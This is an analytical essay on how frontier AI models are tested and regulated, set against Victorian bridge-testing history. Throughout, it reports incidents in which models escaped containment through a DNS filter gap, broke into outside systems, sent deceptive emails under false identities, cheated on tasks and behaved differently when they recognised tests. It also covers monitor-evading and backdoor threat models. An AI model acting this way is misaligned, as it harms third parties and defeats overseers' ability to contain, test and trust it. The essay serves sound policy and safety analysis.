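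Test questions are kept secret for a good reason, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. Secrecy about which kinds of model need testing is harder to justify. John Fowler had a similar problem at Torksey in 1850, when he could not know in advance what would satisfy the inspector. The Board of Trade later put its limit in writing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view and has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, for that purpose.

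The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres that already work for the government under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they are more like the state laboratories that Unwin admired than Kirkaldy's private works.

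The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | Access | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | the developer and its contractors | mainly before release | full for staff, often narrow for contractors | yes, if the company follows its own rule |
| NIST agreements | government staff | before and after release | whatever the company has agreed to give | only if the company agrees |
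| EU AI Act | the developer, and the Commission if it chooses | before and after release | documents, and the model itself if the Commission evaluates it | the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's Act | the developer | before release | the public sees what the developer discloses | no |
| Federal framework | several agencies, with the NSA in a key role | up to 30 days, before partners get the model | a nearly finished model in a secure environment | no |

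The last entry needs a qualification, because the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The federal government can therefore sometimes take a model out of use, but in that case it acted outside its own testing scheme. A developer might reasonably hesitate to volunteer a model for review by a government that has shown it will act on what it learns.

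### The strain on testers

A test is useful only while models can fail it. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer tell them apart. For example, if a model can solve 95% of the problems of a certain kind, its score on a random set of 200 has a typical error of

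√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. Scores of 94% and 97% could then easily come from equally able models. And if one model is in fact far more capable than the other, the benchmark has almost no room left to show it.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its AI agents, given extra training and help from human experts, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells its own tests, so it has some interest in saying this, but Amin Karbasi of Cisco also speaks of "a crisis in benchmarking". He suspects that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the questions.

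Harder tests cost much more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, gave Axios an example for its July 2026 article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client wanted a test in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be attacking other people's systems.

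Testers also have too little time and access. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use prevents large experiments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, thinks these problems arise because companies admit testers voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." Kirkaldy also depended on clients, but they could not limit the force he applied to the iron bars they sent him.

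Some evaluators also want models tested earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Chan agrees that earlier tests and tighter containment and monitoring would help, but doubts that anyone can securely contain a system much smarter than they are.

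### The case for independent auditors

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* had proposed a way to reduce this dependence. Its authors want outside auditors to check a company's safety claims using confidential information, including the inside of the model, training records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system.
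- Level 2 involves more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

The paper recommends that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A developer can change a model or the software around it at any time, so a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks. Bridge inspectors rarely had this problem, though workmen added 18 tons of stone to the Dee bridge on the afternoon of Stephenson's visit.

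If auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, a company can look for a lenient one. The paper proposes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and another body to audit the auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations that would gain business from such a system, including Apollo Research and a company that insures AI, which is a reason to read its forecasts of demand with some care. This doesn't weaken the paper's main point that nobody can verify a confidential safety claim without seeing the confidential evidence.

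### When the tests themselves went wrong

The most serious testing incident of 2026 began in early May, when OpenAI was running AI agents through security tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model. The agents struggled and began to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository. Nolan, citing a talk by OpenAI's researchers, reports that the notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly finished attacks and handed over tasks. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

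About two months passed between the first notes and the breach. In principle, OpenAI could have found the message board on its own systems, just as Stephenson's staff could have asked the painters under the Dee bridge how far the girders sagged. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

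Other testers had similar failures that summer. Irregular, a contractor, set up a cyber test incorrectly, which gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Anthropic had disclosed the same kind of mistake a week earlier. By the end of September it had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

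In July tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what they could do. It counts the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate failures. A public body's tests had still harmed outsiders, whereas a Victorian proof load could not damage bridges elsewhere.

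### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributes the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra, a then unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had required safeguards during development at that level since at least April 2025, so it already had a procedure when the evidence arrived, although the breach probably made that procedure easier to follow.

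The new precautions failed on 20 September, 33 days after they were announced, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. It used a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The mechanism meant to shut the model down did not work.

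OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because a more capable model may behave in ways that nobody foresaw.

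By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes frontier training with no live internet access, and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are the clearest answer so far to Hobbhahn's point about timing, because a bad result can now stop a model well before it reaches the public. However, OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them.

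### From company promises to international ones

Governments responded to the same incidents mainly with agreements that nobody can enforce. On 29 September, nine days after the escape, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start". Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. They also promise to ensure that their models do not hack other systems. These arrangements resemble the auditing system researchers proposed in January, but the accord's one page of terms can hardly settle what an auditor may see or publish.

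On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

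Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Unlike the Paris Call, his proposal has a deadline, but so far it is only a request, with no agreed text and no body to enforce one.

The next table puts three of the incidents on the scale used for bridges and boilers. It includes organisations' inquiries into their own failures, although a strict reading of the first interval would exclude them because no outside authority appointed the investigators.

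| Incident | Failure to inquiry | Inquiry to findings | Findings to common practice | Failure to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face, July 2026 | within weeks | within weeks | unfinished | none yet in US federal law |
| Unauthorised actions in the British institute's tests, July 2026 | within weeks | first findings by 6 August, cause still unclear | unfinished | none yet in British law |
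| OpenAI's research model gets out, 20 September 2026 | within a week | about a week | 59 days to an account of new controls at OpenAI, unfinished elsewhere | none yet in US federal law |

The first two intervals are far shorter than the 95 days and 23 months of the Royal Commission after the Dee collapse, partly because computers log what a model does, whereas pieces of the Dee girder were lost in the river. But a company investigating itself also controls what it publishes. Stephenson, too, gave a quick but incorrect explanation of the collapse of his own bridge.

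The last column may look worse than it is, because early December is less than five months after the July breach. Of the seven historical cases, only Armagh led to a binding rule that quickly.

### Why rules might come faster than for bridges

Frontier AI has few developers. The leaders of six companies could sign the White House accord at one table, whereas eleven bridge companies had bid for a single crossing at Dixon, and almost anyone could open a bridge works. An inspector with a small staff could follow every closed frontier model in the United States. Having few developers helps inspectors less when open models are included. Nolan names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese developers whose downloadable models are close behind the American ones, and the federal framework does not cover such models.

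The British and American public institutes have tested frontier models since 2024, so they would not have to start from nothing if a legislature gave them powers. By contrast, Ohio had nobody to enforce a bridge law in 1877, and Britain had no national laboratory for materials until 1900.

The strongest reason is that legislators have written some rules in advance. The EU's AI Act came two years before the Hugging Face breach, a negative lag on the scale used here. But early rules can miss their target. Lawmakers were mostly thinking of released models, and the breaches came from models under test. The Board of Trade made a comparable mistake at the Tay Bridge, where its inspector tested thoroughly for the weight of trains but not for wind.

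### Why they might come more slowly

Models change faster than inquiries can report. If an inquiry had begun in January 2025 and taken as long as the Royal Commission did, it would have finished in December 2026, with findings about models that developers had long since replaced. Rules about procedure, such as keeping a model offline during training, can avoid this problem, but rules about a model's abilities are much harder to keep current because somebody has to keep writing tests that the newest models can fail.

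Regulators also depend on the companies for access. The Board of Trade's inspectors could go onto a new bridge and test it with locomotives and a measuring rod. The Board could postpone the line's opening by a month at a time, and the railway could not lawfully open it in the meantime. Federal reviewers in 2026 get a similar period, but they see a model only if its developer offers it. The government is also a customer. In June, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, which gives officials a reason to avoid quarrelling with the suppliers.

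Rivalry between states has influenced rules on AI testing, whereas Victorian ministers did not worry that inspecting the Tay Bridge would put Britain behind France. Fear of losing the lead delayed the signing of the June 2026 order by only a few weeks. The order's content changed more, with the review cut from 90 days to 30 and still voluntary. Industry lobbying may explain this equally well, and the two influences are hard to separate when companies cite foreign competition as their reason for opposing a rule.

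The balance of these reasons probably depends on the kind of rule. In the fastest historical cases, governments had a known remedy and an authority that could impose it. For containment, the remedy is largely known: keeping the model off the internet, monitoring it, and making sure it can be shut down. OpenAI adopted these measures within two months of the September escape, and a legislature could plausibly require them of everyone within a year or two. For dangerous abilities, nobody has agreed on a limit comparable to five tons per square inch, and the tests needed to support one become obsolete within months. A binding limit could easily take longer than the twelve years between the Dee collapse and the circular of 1859, unless governments set a crude one sooner in response to a disaster.

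## Where the comparison between iron and AI models holds and fails

An inspector could limit the stress in a bridge to five tons per square inch because engineers knew how to use tests on small bars to judge the strength of a whole bridge. Suppose an engineer tests two bars from a batch of 50, and both break at 20 tons per square inch. The engineer can apply that result to the bridge only if four assumptions hold, and an AI evaluation needs a counterpart to each.

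| Assumption | For a bridge | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The sample stands for the batch | The other 48 bars are like the two that broke | The test questions are like other tasks of that kind |
| The test load stands for service | A pull in the machine is like the pull of a train | Behaviour in the test is like behaviour in use |
| A theory links sample to structure | A formula gives the stress in each girder | Some argument leads from test results to the chance of harm |
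| A margin covers the rest | The iron can bear several times its load | No agreed equivalent |

### Bars and questions

AI testers have one advantage over iron testers, because iron varied from bar to bar, whereas every copy of a released model has the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The tasks given to a model do vary, however. A benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand questions out of countless possible ones, and its score is informative only if those questions are typical.

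For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, and only 16.0% used statistics to show how uncertain the results were. One example in the paper is a mathematics exam where the setters choose convenient numbers because calculators are forbidden. A high score on it does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Tests of iron would have had the same kind of error if makers had sent Kirkaldy only their best bars.

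The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who checked the same papers agreed only moderately. Still, the gap between practice and reporting is wide. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself.

### Test conditions and real use

A one-ton load is the same in a testing machine as in a girder, but the tasks used to test AI models can differ a great deal from real ones. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only invented ones.

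Safety benchmarks also tend to ignore how often a danger arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |
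| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The last column follows the formula. For the bottom two rows, the paper instead gives about 1 in 87 and 1 in 830, which do not follow from its inputs. On the corrected figures, the model answers sexual requests about 800 times as often as requests about self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. A refusal rate alone is as incomplete as the strength of a bar without the load it has to carry.

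### Rare failures and fatigue

Tests under a steady load missed fatigue because a bridge meets its load many thousands of times. Short AI tests can miss rare failures for a similar reason. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests. The chance that a test of 1,000 requests reveals this is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 = 0.01

or 1%. Over a million requests, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

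Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. They measured each question's probability of producing a bad answer, even when it was tiny, rather than recording only whether the question produced one. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added questions.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase:

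10,000 questions: 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, or about 1 in 460

100,000 questions: 2.67 × 2/3 = 1.78, or about 1 in 60

In the researchers' main test of the method on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is probably the closest thing in AI to Hodgkinson's rule for iron beams, because it extends a pattern from small tests to much larger cases. It also shares a weakness with Stephenson's equation for the Dee girders, which was based on much shorter girders. The researchers checked forecasts for up to 90,000 questions, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. They also assumed that real requests resemble the test questions.

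The comparison to metal fatigue holds only partly, because each load damaged an iron bar slightly, while answering questions does not wear out a model's weights. A closer parallel can arise when agents keep notes or share files, since each task then changes the conditions for the next. A test that wiped all files after every task would probably not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents built up before the breach of Hugging Face.

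### No unit and no margin

Engineers can calculate a factor of safety because the breaking weight and the expected load are both measured in tons. AI testers have no unit that measures both what a safeguard can withstand and what users will subject it to. Of the 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. An insult and a recipe for poison gas could therefore each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

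AI developers mostly describe their limits in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For cyberattacks, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin", so its filters block some harmless requests as a precaution. This may well be sensible, but nobody can put a number on that margin, as engineers can with a bridge's factor of safety.

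Victorian engineers also started without an agreed margin, and they used factors of safety for decades without properly understanding fatigue. A rough margin for AI could likewise be useful long before anyone can fully justify it. But the engineers agreed that the factor was the breaking load divided by the working load, and AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent of that ratio.

### When a model recognises the test

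An iron bar cannot behave differently because it is in a testing machine, but an AI model might if it can tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than that developer's older ones.

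These scores show what models can do when asked, while other studies look for signs that models notice tests unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal signals to separate test prompts from real ones. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), reports that Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra voicing suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the previous generation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

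The rates depend heavily on the test, so figures from different tests are hard to compare. In an evaluation of a DeepSeek model, also reported by 新智元, the rate was 77% to 95% when the safety problem was obvious and 25% to 67% when the test looked like ordinary work.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct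 and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Models may therefore respond more to what they think a test is for than to the fact that they are being tested.

Newer models may behave differently because they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on a task in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. With the same mention, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. Peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the figures come from one task. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a related experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested and saw more covert behaviour.

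The bias in AI tests varies even in direction, so testers cannot correct for it as an engineer can correct for a machine that always reads 5% high. OpenAI's models looked worse in tests than in use, while Fable 5.2 would look better if it recognised the test. A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 cyber tests and found three in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, at first believing that everything it encountered was part of a simulation.

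An outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. That was the right decision, but it left the developer without an answer.

### Attackers and new versions

People who attack an AI model search for its weaknesses and can share whatever works, whereas trains and wind do not seek out a bridge's weakest joint. Raising a model's average resistance may achieve little if one method of attack still succeeds. Jones and colleagues' forecasts do not cover this case, because their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts.

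The closest Victorian parallel is armour plate, which Kirkaldy also tested. Gunmakers responded to better armour with heavier guns, so a plate that passed its test could be inadequate a few years later. Similarly, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical way round the safeguards of Fable 5.1, but that finding would be out of date as soon as somebody discovered one.

Models also change quickly. A table of iron strengths could stay useful for decades, but each new model needs fresh tests, and it can be better than earlier models in some ways and worse in others. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it was less honest under pressure than recent ones. On overall misaligned behaviour, it did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice published a post arguing that models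 often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested.

Systems with identical weights can still behave differently. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, so a result for one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Independent testers and the reading of breaks

The comparison works better for institutions than for measurements. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, but an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Although Anthropic rated the incident as minor, it is a good reason to use outside testers, who may try things the developer has not.

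Some AI evaluators also avoid Kirkaldy's dependence on fees. According to 新智元, METR raised about $71 million in half a year from foundations and individuals, not from the companies whose models it tests. METR therefore has one less reason to please developers, although it still needs them to give it access.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, resembles the study of broken iron. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examines a model's internal signals during its audits. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to influence a particular choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.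 Similarly, many Victorian engineers could see that a break was crystalline but did not know what that meant.

Researchers can alter a model's internal signals and repeat the same test, an advantage over Kirkaldy, who could not mend a broken bar and break it again in another way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This is strong evidence that the method can work, though they knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

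### The case against relying on tests alone

Dalrymple and colleagues use several of these differences to argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a very capable model. Their argument has four parts:

- Tests can miss faults, and a saboteur could even plant one that is practically impossible to find without knowing what triggers it.
- Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs.
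- The conditions of real use drift away from those of the test, and powerful AI speeds this up by changing the world around it.
- A model with bad aims could recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

The fourth part weakens the comparison most, because more tests of the same kind give such a model more chances to behave well without giving the testers any new information.

The paper acknowledges that better tests can support stronger claims. If two detectors each miss 1 danger in 1,000 and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in a million. If the second instead misses a tenth of the dangers that get past the first, together they miss 1 in 10,000. Separate safeguards can easily seem independent, but this is hard to establish. The ties on the Tay Bridge had many separate lugs, but the foundry had made them all with the same badly shaped holes.

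The paper's remedy, a proof or probability bound, relies on a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that somebody still has to show that the mathematical model matches reality. He adds that even a small AI model is far too large for existing proof tools, and would rather people asked directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

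*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the mathematical model must be cautious but need not be exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. A monitor can also watch for readings that the model did not predict, then hand control to a simpler and safer system.

This reply is convincing for a power station, where engineers can list most of the quantities that matter, but much less so for a chatbot, because nobody can put a comparable limit on what people will do with its answers. The Tay Bridge also supports the critics' point, since an engineer could have used Bouch's wind allowance of 10 pounds per square foot, made no mistakes in the calculation, and still have approved the bridge.

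The research has since changed direction. Dalrymple ran a programme on these methods at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved so fast that paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that work to tools for checking AI output such as software. She also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to release powerful AI only through a mathematically checked "gatekeeper".

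Neither change refutes the original argument. The critics have weakened the case for the proposed remedy more than the diagnosis, and the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues want testing to continue alongside proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks proofs should be one of several methods.

### Spaceflight as a rival model

Some writers prefer a different precedent for evaluating AI. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, recommends NASA's Moon programme. Each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could go ahead, and the contractor that built a system was not the only judge of whether it worked. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA halted the programme for twenty months and redesigned the spacecraft. The post proposes similar stages for AI, with an independent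 body that can stop a developer from moving to the next one.

The proposals are reasonable, but the post's account of the history behind them is too simple. NASA sent Apollo 8 round the Moon in December 1968 partly because the lunar module, which it had planned to test first, was late. This contradicts the post's claim that NASA never rearranged its milestones to suit the schedule. The Soviet Union also suspended crewed flights for about 18 months after the Soyuz 1 pilot died in 1967, although the post claims it did not stop after its failures. NASA was buying spacecraft for its own use, whereas AI developers compete to sell to the public, which makes them more like the companies that bid for the bridge at Dixon.

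Spaceflight is more useful for studying how people come to discount warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happened before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, managers found the erosion easier to accept. By the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe.

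The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster, but that record was weak evidence of its safety. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as working engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79. The record was therefore likely even if the engineers were right, and it could not support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Stephenson made a similar mistake when he cited months of safe traffic over the Dee bridge.

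Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see the same danger in AI companies. They identify four causes: pressure to deliver, false comfort from past success, information that never reaches the people who decide, and overseers who lose their independence. For the last, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the regulator. AI companies likewise write most of their own safety rules and judge whether they have met them.

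Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence does not prove their case. They chose three organisations that had already suffered disasters, so their study cannot show how often this kind of drift leads to disaster. Changes to a company's safety policy could also mean that the company is learning. The researchers suggest looking at what prompts the changes. New safety information would point to learning, while moves by competitors would point to normalisation.

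In its System Card of September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber tests. This looks like learning, but the company also released the model, which a critic could take as a sign that a higher risk had become acceptable. A single revision is not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

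### Whether to write rules early

Brunel feared in 1848 that official rules would turn the errors of the day into law, and the state of AI testing strengthens his objection. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only risks that researchers have already defined. A law that required good scores on them could shift effort from new dangers to familiar ones. ARIA's programme also illustrates the risk of writing current thinking into law, because experts designed it in early 2024 and had to change its direction in less than two years. A legislature would find such a change much harder.

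Procedural rules can also become outdated. The Apollo post recommends giving outside testers at least 60 working days (12 weeks) with each frontier model, which it says is three times the minimum in the EU's code of practice. Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so tests of Fable 5.1 would still have been under way when Fable 5.2 was ready. Supporters of the proposal might welcome the delay, but developers would have a strong reason to call each new model a minor update.

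Barkett and colleagues argue that safeguards work better if people build them before commercial pressure peaks. They do not think more rules would be enough, since an organisation can follow every procedure and still drift towards disaster. They want safety staff with the authority to stop a release, and outside investigators who can publish their findings in full.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that investigators could still test the surviving spans after the Dee collapse, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy at once, and millions of people may be using the model. A developer can correct or withdraw every copy of a closed model quickly, while British railways took decades to replace their cast-iron girders. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Barkett and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently large AI failure might be impossible to recover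 from, or too confusing for anyone to learn from.

If an unrecoverable AI failure is a real possibility, waiting for better knowledge before setting rules is much riskier than it was with bridges. A crude early rule might delay a useful technology by some years, as the five-ton limit perhaps delayed steel, but people can correct that mistake later. Whether an early rule is worth the delay depends on how likely an unrecoverable failure is, which AI evaluations cannot yet estimate.
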